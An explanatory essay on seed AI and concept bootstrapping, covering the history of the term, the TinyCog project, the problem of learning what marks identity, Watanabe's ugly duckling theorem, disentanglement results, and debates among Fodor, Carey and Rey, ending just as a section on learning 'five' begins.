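# Seed AI bootstrapping: how a self-improving system could learn its own concepts from a small core

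## What a seed AI is, and the words this subject uses

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts from a limited core and improves itself, including its own design. The core is everything the designers put in before the system starts learning: program code, data, goals, the properties it can detect in its input, and any model they trained beforehand. The system is supposed to produce the rest, so it needs concepts that nobody wrote down for it, both of things in the world and of the parts of its own program. The designers have to explain where those concepts will come from.

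### The term and its history

The term "seed AI" dates from 1998 at the latest. In September of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, announced a half-finished web document in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. One of the joking alternative titles he gave it was "The Art of Seed AIs". When a correspondent on a mailing list compared seed AI to the evolution of life, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had invented the term and that it meant something else. A seed AI, he wrote, understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better infrastructure through nanotechnology.

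The correspondent asked how anyone would make a program "understand". Yudkowsky replied two days later, pointing to a section of his document titled "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". He also said that artificial life researchers might have coined the same term for something different. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), from the same period, he described the seed as "initially dumber than human" and set 2010 as the target date for building one, though he preferred 2005.

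The idea of a self-improving machine is older than the term "seed AI". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". That has not happened, though Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that computers already improve themselves in narrow domains. The term had reached the academic literature by 2015, when Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* surveyed types of self-improving software and the computational limits on them.

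Writers disagree about how much a seed must contain. The wiki entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and whose success depends on "adequate starting conditions". Yudkowsky (2002) required much more in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and he denied that it could avoid the problem of general intelligence by starting from an unintelligent core. He argued that self-improvement helps only once the system has some intelligence.

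Alan Turing proposed something close to a seed AI in 1950. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might program an adult mind in fifty years if they wasted nothing. As a quicker way, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that it would be easy to program.

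Turing treated the blank sheets as optional. He thought the child machine could be as simple as possible, or could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with definitions and propositions filling most of its memory. The teacher would also have a large part in supplying categories, by pointing things out and naming them. One rule Turing imagined would let the machine use a class only if it was a subclass of one the teacher had already mentioned.

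The seed AI Yudkowsky proposed differs from Turing's child machine mainly in that it does its own redesigning. In Turing's proposal, an experimenter builds one child machine, sees how well it learns, and builds another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Learning changes only the machine's shorter-lived rules, while its basic rules of operation stay fixed. According to Proudfoot (2017), AI researchers ignored the child machine for many years, until roboticists took up the aim of building a machine with an infant's cognitive capacities.

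### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

"Bootstrapping" can mean that a system improves its own code or that it acquires concepts it did not have at the start. Either can happen without the other. An image classifier that learns to recognise cats gains a category without any change to its code. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can process its own source code and become faster without learning anything about its purpose.

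In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky calls tools like the compiler an obvious but tiny step, because they speed a program up without putting any pressure on it to become better organised. A chess program, for example, might lose games because its routine for judging exchanges overlooks pinned pieces. To repair itself, the program has to pick that routine out from the rest of its code, represent what the routine is supposed to do, and recognise that some new piece of code would do the job better. All of this requires concepts that apply to pieces of software.

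*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a sense that would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives shapes. This "codic cortex" would first have to register low-level features, such as a line that uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid, and then higher-level features such as modularity. The system would next form concepts that connect the code with what the code is about (Yudkowsky's example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe). Only then could it write new code to fit a concept. He had already argued, in a mailing-list reply of June 1999, that an AI needs no artificial world to ground its thoughts because code is its native sensory environment.

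A system can modify itself without concepts, and can even improve that way if it has a good test and enough time, but it cannot aim the changes. Evolution produced eyes and brains by random change and selection, with no representation of an eye anywhere in the process. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper treats evolution as the limiting case of design-and-test, in which the designer has zero intelligence, the changes are random, and the test applies only to the whole organism. Turing expected his experimenter to do better than evolution because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will cure it.

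The 2002 paper also describes a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI to help build itself. A weak AI can understand only small parts of any complicated system, including itself. It would therefore start with small components, using measures of success that the programmers supply, and could take on larger ones only as its understanding grew.

### One pawn or two

English uses "the same" for several relations, including identity and membership in a category. Identity means being one individual thing across different appearances. For example, a white chess pawn on e2 looks like a ball on a tapering stem when photographed from the side and like circles inside circles when photographed from directly above, but both pictures show one pawn. A category is a set of different things that one treats as alike. Side-view photographs of the white pawns on d2 and e2 look nearly interchangeable, but they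 show two objects that belong to one category.

A feature is a property that the system can detect in its input, such as colour, outline, height or the square a piece stands on. Different features help with different questions:

- Outline is good evidence that something is a pawn as long as the camera stays at the side. It does not help to tell the d2 pawn from the e2 pawn.
- The square settles which pawn it is at any one moment, because two pieces cannot stand on the same square. It stops working once the pawn moves to e4.
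- Colour survives both the change of camera and the move. A feature that stays the same while a thing's appearance changes is an invariant. But all eight white pawns have this one, so it cannot single any of them out.

A learner that grouped pictures by overall resemblance would put the side views of two different pawns together and separate the two pictures of the same pawn, because the side views look much more alike.

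For a seed AI, a concept is a reusable internal representation that can pick out things and combine with other concepts. A detector that fires whenever a pawn is in view can only pick things out. The chess concept "doubled pawns" combines *pawn*, *colour*, *file* and *two*. It means two pawns that share both a colour and a file (a column of the board). A system that mistook two camera views of the e2 pawn for two pawns would wrongly report doubled pawns.

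### Two programs that compute the same thing

Self-improvement also needs another kind of sameness, called equivalence. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. For example, two short programs can both add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One runs a loop and performs *n* additions. The other computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes three operations however large *n* is. These programs are equivalent, but their texts have almost nothing in common, and a reader who didn't know the formula would have no reason to connect them.

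To make one of its components faster or tidier without breaking whatever relies on it, a system has to recognise when two programs are equivalent. If program *q* is equivalent to program *p*, then *q* can replace *p* without changing the outputs, and it may use less time or memory. Not all self-improvement preserves equivalence, since a better chess player must at some point choose different moves.

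A LessWrong comment about a *sensory modality for code* makes a related point about the codic cortex, that the word "code" suggests text when the system needs to perceive the computation. In 2000, Yudkowsky had suggested that the system could do this by running each line on, say, a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what the line does.

Such a picture can mislead. Suppose that both adding programs run on a machine that stores whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (32 binary digits) and starts again from 0 when a result is too large. The two programs agree for every *n* up to 65,535. At 65,536, the loop still gives the right sum, 2,147,516,416, but the formula gives 32,768 because it first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537, which exceeds the limit. Testing eleven hundred inputs below that point would reveal no difference between the programs.

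Deliberately testing large values could catch this fault, but no method works for every fault of this kind, because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This is a standard result of computability theory. Turing described the difficulty informally in 1950. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. It used only a thousand units of storage, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answers to untried numbers. A self-improving system can prove equivalence in favourable cases, but in the rest it has to act on evidence, much as it does with pawns.

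### What a starting core can contain: TinyCog

Early plans for seed AI called for a lot of manual work at the start. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first milestones are getting the parts to work in isolation, and then getting them to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers have scripted in advance.

TinyCog is a small open-source project written in a few thousand lines of Prolog, a logic-programming language. Bergmann (2015) calls it a "minimalist cognitive architecture", that is, a general plan for a mind-like program. Its modules include a store for scenes and objects, a small logic for defining concepts, a planner, and a set of lasting goals for each agent. It also has a test world called the Hunter Domain, in which hunters and deer move about a field of 1,000 by 1,000 units.

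The project's *Bootstrapping* page lays out six levels that lead from this core to a seed AI:

1. **Hand coding.** Programmers write the algorithms for reasoning and planning.
2. **Terminology.** They define concepts and relations in a description logic, a formal language for stating which concepts fall under which. The sample entry makes "human" a sub-concept of "animate" with exactly two human parents.
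3. **Training sets.** They compile data by hand, mainly to supply plans and ways of breaking tasks into smaller ones.
4. **Training domain.** The system practises in a limited simulated world. People can save the skills it develops, clean them up by hand and start the next simulation from them.
5. **Social training domains.** Several agents interact, using simplified language. The plan expects the hunters to work out how to hunt in packs.
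6. **Real world.** The system meets input that nobody foresaw, and recordings of that input can serve as further training domains.

The seed AI comes at the end of this ladder, which fits Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement needs a working intelligence first. By the project's own account, the system has no freedom at the first three levels. The design does allow for some self-knowledge. According to a TinyCog summary of the underlying theory, introspection turns the system's internal data structures into diagrams it can reason about.

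The core already contains much of what a seed AI would have to learn. From the entry for "human", the system can infer that a human is animate, but the entry doesn't help it recognise one, and the definition itself uses the word "human". The project also decided to leave out perception and work only in simulation. A simulated deer can therefore reach the planner already separated from the other deer and labelled "deer", so the pawn problem need not arise. The plan lists concepts among the things a training domain should produce, but gives no procedure for forming them.

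TinyCog remains a plan. The project's main page has a status list for version 0.0.1, which shows basic scene structures, a minimal description logic and two tests based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, one of them "still buggy". The list marks the Hunter Domain, the only training domain in development, as unfinished, and mentions no plans or concepts that the system has learned. The most recent files on the download page date from October 2015.

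## Why learning what marks identity seems to need identity first

TinyCog's simulator supplies deer that are already separated and labelled, but a camera supplies only one appearance after another. The system has to work out which appearances belong to the same animal and which features reliably show that they do. Each task seems to need the other done first.

The argument has four premises:

1. A feature marks identity if it stays constant across the appearances of one thing and differs between things.
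2. To check whether a feature does this, a learner must already know which appearances belong to the same thing.
3. To find out which appearances belong to the same thing, a learner needs features that mark identity.
4. The learner starts with neither the groups nor the features.

If all four premises hold, the circularity prevents the learner from ever finding out which features mark identity. But infants and many machines learn to recognise things, so at least one premise must be false for them.

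### Four sightings

Suppose a learner has seen two things, each twice. One sighting was large and red, one small and red, one large and blue, and one small and blue. A thing's colour and size can both change between sightings. The four sightings can form two pairs in three ways: by colour, by size, or by a third feature that has no English name. Call a sighting "miv" if it is large and red or small and blue.

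| Sighting | Colour | Size | Miv? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | red | large | yes |
| Small red | red | small | no |
| Large blue | blue | large | no |
| Small blue | blue | small | yes |

If colour marks identity, there is a red thing and a blue thing, and both change size. If size marks identity, there is a large thing and a small thing, and both change colour. If being miv marks identity, one thing is large when it is red and small when it is blue, and the other is small when it is red and large when it is blue. A real iron bar behaves much like the first of these, since it is slightly longer and glows red when hot, and is shorter and blue-grey when cold.

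The sightings fit all three groupings equally well. A learner might test colour by grouping the sightings by colour and then checking whether colour stayed constant within each group. It would, because the groups were made by colour. Size and miv would pass the same test, so the learner cannot use it to choose among the three.

Very little extra information settles the matter:

- **One labelled pair.** A teacher says that the large red thing and the small red thing are the same. The two blue sightings must then be the other thing, and only the grouping by colour survives. (Hearing that the two red sightings show *different* things would help less, since it leaves both size and miv.)
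- **One rule.** The designers build in "colour counts". The learner gets the same grouping without a teacher.
- **One continuous view.** The learner watches the large red thing shrink and stay red. If it treats whatever it follows without a break as one thing, it has its first pair.

The learner in the example also knows that there are two things, each seen twice. Real learners often lack this knowledge, and without it there are fifteen ways to group the four sightings, from four separate things to one thing seen four times. The labelled pair would still leave five of these possible.

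### Which premise fails

The definition in premise 1 is stricter than it needs to be. A feature is useful whenever two appearances of one thing agree on it more often than appearances of two different things do. A surname, for example, is good evidence of who someone is, even though people can change theirs. But relaxing the definition doesn't remove the circularity, because a learner can't estimate either frequency without knowing which appearances belong to the same thing.

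Premise 2 is true, but a small sample is enough. The four sightings form six pairs, and only one pair needed a label. With a larger collection, a learner can measure how each feature behaves in the labelled sample and apply the result to the rest. Premise 4 is false if the learner starts with labels, which give it some groups, or with a built-in rule such as "colour counts", which gives it a feature.

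Continuity over time counts against premise 3. The learner that watched the red thing shrink grouped two appearances together before it knew whether colour or size mattered. One could reply that an unbroken path is itself a feature that marks identity and that the designers built it in, which would make premise 4 the false one instead. I think the choice matters little, because either way the learner gets its groups from one source and uses them to test other features.

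A learner can start from a rough guess and improve it by repetition only if premises 2 and 3 are too strict in requiring correct groups and reliable features. The learner guesses some groups, estimates from them which features hold steady, regroups, and repeats, as statisticians do when they match records. This doesn't help with the four sightings, because the learner ends up relying on whichever feature it favoured at the start, colour or size. But suppose that the red sightings are also striped and the blue ones plain. A learner that begins by pairing the sightings that agree on most features will pair red with red. It then finds that colour and pattern held steady while size changed, so it stops relying on size. It has assumed that features which go together are probably marking the same thing.

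### The ugly duckling theorem

The rule "agree on most features" isn't a neutral place to start, because it depends on which features count and how much. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct things are exactly as similar as any other two. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

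The proof counts the properties that two items share. Treat a property as the set of items that have it. Among *n* items there are 2ⁿ possible sets, because each item is either in or out. If a set contains two particular items, only the other *n* − 2 are free to be in or out, so any two items share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

With four sightings there are 16 sets, and any two sightings appear together in 4 of them. The large red and small red sightings appear together in the set of just those two (the property of being red), the two sets that add one of the blue sightings, and the set of all four. The large red and small blue sightings also appear together in the set of just those two (the property of being miv), the two sets that add one more sighting, and the set of all four.

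The theorem assumes that there are finitely many distinguishable items, that every set of them counts as a property, and that all the sets have equal weight. Each set is counted once, however many ways there are to describe it. "Red" and "striped" pick out the same two sightings in the example above, so Watanabe counts them as one property, and the majority that put the red sightings together disappears.

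A learner avoids the theorem's result by counting only some properties. If only red, blue, large and small count, the large red sighting shares one property with the small red one, one with the large blue one and none with the small blue one. This rules out miv but still gives colour and size equal weight.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) keeps all the sets but weights each by the length of a program that generates it, so that simpler properties count for more. "Red" then outweighs "large and red, or small and blue". But program length depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic words are "miv" and "large", "red" needs the longer definition: a sighting is red if it is both miv and large, or neither. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same kind of problem with the invented colour "grue", which means green until some date and blue afterwards. By a standard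 result, changing the language alters program lengths by no more than a fixed amount. That amount matters little when there is a lot of data, but it can determine the outcome when there are only four sightings.

### Finding the features in the first place

The example also made the task easier by giving the learner colour and size as separate features. A camera provides only pixel values, so a system has to discover that colour is one of the ways its pictures vary before it can test whether colour marks identity.

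Researchers call this disentanglement. They suppose that a few independent factors, such as colour, size and position, generate each picture. The system should turn the picture into a short list of numbers in which a change to one factor changes one number. The learning is unsupervised if the system sees only unlabelled pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, which are assumptions that make a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well.

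Their theorem concerns a list of two or more independent factors, **z** = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), whose joint probability density is the product *p*(*z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*_d). It states that infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* turn this list into a new one in which every factor depends on all the old factors, yet *f*(**z**) has exactly the same probability distribution as **z**. Here "depends on" means that ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ, the rate at which the *i*-th new factor changes with the *j*-th old one, is almost never zero for any *i* and *j*.

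The proof constructs such a function. With two factors, colour and size, it goes like this:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which spreads its values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each percentile into a bell curve. Two independent bell curves of equal width make a round cloud of points.
3. Rotate the cloud by 45 degrees. It looks the same as before, but each axis now measures a mixture of colour and size.
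4. Undo the stretching and the percentiles, so that the new factors have the same ranges and distributions as the old ones.

There are infinitely many such functions because any angle works except a multiple of 90 degrees. One can describe the source of the pictures in terms of colour and size or in terms of two mixtures of them. Both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a system that has only the pictures can't tell which is right. If it separates the factors in one description, it mixes those in the other.

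The four sightings are a small example of this. If all four are equally common, colour is independent of size but also of miv, so the frequencies give no reason to treat size as the real factor and miv as the derived one.

Locatello and colleagues thought the theorem would not surprise specialists. Work on separating mixed signals had reached a similar result for arbitrary nonlinear mixtures by 1999. Added assumptions can make it possible to recover the original signals, for example when the mixing is linear and the signals do not follow bell curves. The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to others.

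The paper also reports an experiment with 12,600 models. The researchers tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuilds the picture from them. Each method changes the training objective in a way that should encourage the numbers to match separate factors. They trained models with each method at six strengths of this change, from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of pictures. The pictures showed simple shapes, toys and cars, and some of the shapes had patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind them.

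The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

The researchers also found no dependable way to pick out the good models without labels. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its pictures, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting on one set of pictures and using it on another. When they used the same measure of disentanglement on both sets, this did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. All six measures of disentanglement require either many pictures with known factors or full knowledge of how the pictures were made. This illustrates premise 2, because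 even when a model had found the right features, nobody could confirm it without information that the model didn't have.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help systems learn later tasks from fewer examples. The researchers advised caution about this finding because so few of their models had separated the factors well. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), keeps the theorem and adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

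The theorem rules out success for *arbitrary* sources of pictures, but real pictures may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. Locatello and colleagues stressed that the bias must suit both the model and the data. They named grouped pictures, pictures in time order and interaction with the world as promising additions. Later theorems show that pairs of pictures known to share some factors can be enough to recover the factors. These results do not contradict the original theorem, because they give the learner more than separate pictures.

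### Fodor's stronger claim

The circularity is about which features to trust. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued that nobody can learn any concept. In one of his examples, retold in the blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013), someone looks at a series of cards and gets a cookie for each correct identification of a "miv" card and a bolt of lightning for each mistake.

Suppose the miv cards are the large red ones and the small blue ones. To earn the cookies, the subject has to form the hypothesis that a card is miv if and only if it is large and red, or small and blue. But anyone who can form this hypothesis already has the concept it uses, so the subject learns from the cookies only that the hypothesis is correct. Fodor called this process "belief fixation" and denied that it was concept learning.

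*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the argument. In 1975, Fodor argued that learning cannot increase what a mind is able to express. A new concept is either a combination of old ones, which the mind could already express, or a primitive, which no combination of old concepts can express. The learner cannot learn a primitive because it has no way to state the hypothesis it would need to test. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to Python, where no program can enable the language to express something it could not express before. The argument also applies to systems that don't think in sentences. A neural network's design fixes the possible settings of its weights, and training only chooses among them.

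In 1981, Fodor added that attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms had nearly all failed. He reasoned that most everyday concepts must be primitive and therefore innate, including the concept of a carburetor, though he admitted, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he had decided that even concepts that obviously combine simpler ones cannot be learned. He argued that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept *green or triangular*.

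### Expressible but not yet possessed

The natural reply is that being able to build a concept is different from having it. A learner with the features "red" and "large" and the operations "and", "or" and "not" can express all 16 sets of sightings in Watanabe's count. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of item, and the number of sets has 309 digits. No learner has all of those concepts available for use. A learner has the features and the operations for combining them, and it still has to find the few combinations worth keeping.

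Fodor himself suggested something like this in 1981. A mind might at first have a complex concept only as a hypothesis, and be able to use it in memory, perception and reasoning only once the evidence confirms it. Learning would then expand what the mind can do with the concept. Fodor withdrew the suggestion in his 2008 argument, which counts testing a hypothesis as already thinking with the concept.

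Michael Deigan, in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), rejects that step. Doing something once does not show that one was able to do it, since a beginner might hit a bullseye by luck. Many cognitive scientists think minds produce hypotheses by random sampling. A learner could arrive at the right hypothesis by chance, without any prior ability to think it, and then keep it because it passes the test. Similarly, a computer program's search routine can assemble a formula at random and score it before any other part of the program can use it.

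*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores parts of its earlier solutions and builds new concepts from them. The model predicts that people who see the same evidence in different orders will learn different concepts. The definition of "miv" needs four feature words, but once the learner has stored it under that name, a longer definition can use "miv" as a single word. A learner with limited time may then reach ideas it would otherwise never have tried, although the range of concepts it could express in principle stays the same.

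Rule and Piantadosi accept that range as fixed, and think people probably already have all of it. But they argue that learning changes what a person can express in practice, because memory and time are limited. They also argue that possessing a concept should be a matter of degree, measured with information theory. I think the distinction between expressing and possessing a concept defeats the 2008 version for combinations, but not for primitives. A learner whose features carry no information about colour can't produce "red" by combining them.

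### Carey, Rey and Beck

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks people learn new primitives. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), she accepts Fodor's view that most everyday concepts have no definition, but denies that all learning is hypothesis testing or that every new concept is a logical construction from old ones.

Carey's simplest example is the indigo bunting, a migratory bird. A nestling watches the night sky turn, finds the centre of rotation and stores the pattern of stars around it, which it later uses to find north. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds steered by that point instead. Carey argues that the bird has a mechanism that produces one kind of representation from one kind of input, without considering alternatives or combining earlier concepts. Rule and Piantadosi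 are less sure that this is a new concept, since the bird may only be filling in the location of something it already represents.

Carey describes a similar mechanism in people. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a new concept, roughly "the same kind of thing as that". Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends much of Fodor's argument, asks why the concept covers kangaroos and not "kangadiles", which are kangaroos until 2040 and crocodiles afterwards. Carey answers that the mechanism is built to produce concepts of ordinary kinds, and that psychologists have to discover its constraints by experiment. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the learner gets a new primitive because its starting core already has an inductive bias towards the right sort of sameness.

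Rey's main objection, in *Innate and Learned* (2014), is that evidence about which concepts children use doesn't bear on what their minds can express. He calls a concept "manifest" when a person can use it in thought, and "possessed" when it could become manifest. (The previous section used "possession" for what Rey calls manifestation.) Carey replies that Rey's sense of possession is empty, because everybody agrees that any concept a person ends up with was possible for that person. For her, the question is which concepts are available to learn *with*.

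Carey and Rey disagree most sharply about numbers. On Carey's account, a child first learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of meaningless sounds. The child then connects the first few words to small groups of objects, using an inborn ability to keep track of three or four things at once. Finally, the child notices that each of these words stands for one more object than the word before it, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Rey objects that a child who notices the pattern must already understand "one greater than", which is most of what the account was meant to explain.

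*Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021) sets out Jacob Beck's defence of Carey, which is that a child's mind can follow a rule before it represents one. To track three toys, the child opens one mental file for each toy, so the files match the toys one to one even though the child has no concept of one-to-one matching. Similarly, a person can reason correctly without being able to state the laws of logic. Counting games then teach the child which word to say last. Together, these constraints give meaning to the words up to "four", and the child can generalise from there.

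Generalising raises the same problem as the four sightings. A child who can count to twelve has heard nothing that rules out starting again at "one" after twelve. Beck accepts this, but says that every theory of learning from examples has the same problem, so it is not a special weakness of Carey's theory.

De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, are not convinced by his answer to Rey. They agree that children rely on such constraints, but find it unclear what a constraint is or how it leads a child to give a word a new role. An earlier computer model of number learning specified the steps precisely, but it selected among hypotheses that its designers had made expressible from the start, which is how Fodor said all learning works. Carey has conceded that inborn logic might be rich enough to express arithmetic. If it is, she would give up the claim that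 children gain expressive power from learning to count, but keep her account of how they come to use numbers.

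## Yudkowsky's 2002 design of hand-built senses and learned concepts

Carey and Rey disagree about what a child must already have to gain a concept. The designer of a seed AI faces a practical version of this question when deciding which parts of the mind to write by hand. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky proposed that programmers should build the AI's senses and that the AI should learn its own concepts from what those senses deliver. Nobody built the system. The paper's examples are thought experiments, and there are no measurements of how well the design works.

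The design has five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level needs the one beneath it. In a 2001 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky complained that older AI programs could represent how concepts fit together but had only tokens in the programming language LISP in place of the concepts themselves. His 2002 example is a program that has a symbol for "hamburger" and can recognise the typed word, but can't recognise a hamburger by sight or smell.

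### What the programmers build and what the AI learns

Yudkowsky uses "sensory modality" to mean a sense that processes its input as well as recording it, as a camera does. It consists of layers of detectors, each of which finds features in the output of the layer below. The human eye works this way. It has about 105 million light receptors but only about a million fibres leading to the brain, and cells in the retina pick out contrasts and moving edges before any signal leaves the eye.

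Yudkowsky uses senses to explain how a mind identifies a particular object, and concepts to explain how it groups objects into categories. A sense lets a viewer see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn, while seeing that two butterflies are the same kind of thing takes a concept. Programmers build the senses in advance, and the AI learns the concepts from experience.

Yudkowsky says the two levels, senses and concepts, overlap, and he mentions in passing that some learned concepts refer to one particular object, which the AI may meet several times. So a sense could represent a pawn as the same object while it tilts in view, but recognising that pawn the next day would take something learned. The two concepts he works through in detail, "red" and "five", are categories, so they don't show how the AI would learn to recognise a particular object.

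### Keeping a colour constant

The paper's main example of a sense that delivers identity is colour vision. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. Two different surfaces can therefore send the eye exactly the same light, as in this simplified case with only red and blue light:

| Surface | Share reflected (red, blue) | Light falling on it (red, blue) | Light reaching the eye (red, blue) |
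|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish | 60%, 30% | 100, 200 | 60, 60 |
| Bluish | 30%, 60% | 200, 100 | 60, 60 |

Given the lighting, a visual system could divide it out and recover the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, which is a property of the surface and stays the same all day. Yudkowsky cites 1964 measurements of daylight under 622 conditions of weather and time of day, showing that it varies in only three ways: between light and dark, between yellow and blue (direct sun or shade), and between red and green (which depends on the height of the sun and the water vapour in the air). A few numbers can therefore describe natural light, which would be impossible if it varied independently at every wavelength.

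The psychologist Roger Shepard used this result to explain why people have three kinds of colour receptor. Natural surfaces vary along roughly five to seven dimensions, so three kinds are too few to tell all surfaces apart. On Shepard's account, which Yudkowsky says he has severely simplified, three is exactly the number needed to correct for changes in daylight, so that a surface looks the same colour whenever someone sees it.

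Yudkowsky concludes that the designer of a sense should look for invariants. Asking what makes a thing look the same on two occasions leads to three types of receptor, rather than the five or more that would come from asking which regularities the data contain. But the correction works only because evolution built an assumption about daylight into the eye, so no individual animal had to discover it. Locatello and colleagues proved that a learner must have an inductive bias of this kind.

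### Senses for billiard balls, Go and code

Yudkowsky advised against copying human vision because it is complicated and suits a world the young AI would not live in. He proposed virtual worlds with senses designed for them, and listed three in order of difficulty: billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and computer code.

The lowest layer of each sense would read much the same data structures that the simulation runs on. Most of the processing in human vision goes to working out which solid objects produced the light on the retina, and Yudkowsky wanted to skip that work. He expected that if programmers blurred the simulated world and then wrote machinery to reconstruct it, the two efforts would cancel out. He still called skipping it dangerous because doing so departs so far from biology.

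It also removes much of the problem of identity. A billiards simulator would normally keep one record for each ball and update the ball's position as it rolls. As with TinyCog's deer, a sense that reads those records doesn't need to match the ball now on the left with the one that was on the right. In Go, a stone stays on its point until an opponent captures it, but recognizing a group of stones as the same group while it grows would take more work.

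Code is much harder. Yudkowsky asks which features would make two programs for the Fibonacci sequence look like the same piece of code. In this sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the 30th number by calling itself to find the 29th and the 28th, each of which leads to two more calls. An iterative program keeps the last two numbers and adds them repeatedly. The simplest recursive version makes 2,692,537 calls, while the iterative version needs about 30 additions.

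Sorting by running time, or by whether the code contains a loop, would separate these programs. A feature such as "adds the two previous results" would group them together, but a programmer would think of it only after noticing that the programs do the same thing. It also would not help with the loop and the formula that both add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Yudkowsky raises the question but does not propose a list of features.

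Yudkowsky did not want a code sense that worked equally well on all possible code, because he thought it would probably be extracting the wrong information. In the human eye, only the receptors work on every possible image. The next layer already relies on the kind of order found in natural scenes and would be useless on random dots.

### Learning "red" from locks and keys

Yudkowsky illustrates concept learning with a game in which the AI has to find the objects that open a lock. The rule, which the AI doesn't know, is that red objects are keys. Learning goes like this:

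1. The AI tries objects and finds out which of them open the lock. This gives it a group of keys.
2. A background process keeps checking whether the members of any current group cluster on some feature.
3. It finds that the keys lie close together in colour, compared with all the objects on offer. Their sizes and positions are as varied as everyone else's.
4. The AI checks the cluster and computes its centre and its spread.
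5. It stores a new concept made up of the feature (colour), the central value and the spread.
6. It uses the concept to choose. Once it has picked a correct object at the first try in five trials running, the programmers assume that it has learned the rule.

The comparison in step 3 is essential because if every object in the game were red, the keys would cluster on red too, and the cluster would not be evidence about the lock. The stored spread also lets the concept apply in degrees, so crimson can be a better example of red than pink is.

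The concept must also work in reverse, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to combine concepts by picturing them. To imagine a red lemon, the AI would load the central value for red into a colour control, which is the detector run in reverse. The lemon should keep its edges, texture and shading. A detector trained to respond to red could not guide this alone, since a flat, bright red patch in the shape of a lemon would probably score higher than a realistic red lemon.

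Yudkowsky admits that learning to recognise red is "relatively trivial" for a system with a good sense of sight. The visual system has already divided the scene into objects and measured their colours. The game provides a labelled sample set by identifying which objects are keys, so the AI only has to find out which feature matters.

Clustering on one feature can't find a rule that depends on a combination of two features. Suppose the keys are the "miv" objects from the earlier example, the large red ones and the small blue ones. Half the keys are red and half are large, just as in the whole collection, so neither colour nor size alone distinguishes them.

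The method also fails on a sequence in which red and green keys alternate, because no single cluster includes the successes and excludes the failures. But once the AI has learned "red" and "green", it can describe the sequence as red, green, red, green, which it could not do when colour was only a set of coordinates. A separate detector for repetition can then pick up the pattern.

A clustering method cannot learn some simple rules. Yudkowsky imagines keys whose colours all lie on the surface of a sphere in a three-dimensional colour space. The method would store the centre of the sphere, where there are no keys. He doubts that a person would find this rule either and does not count the failure against the design. He thinks that a method for forming concepts need not represent every possible regularity, and that a good system would have several methods.

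### Building "five" out of pegs and holes

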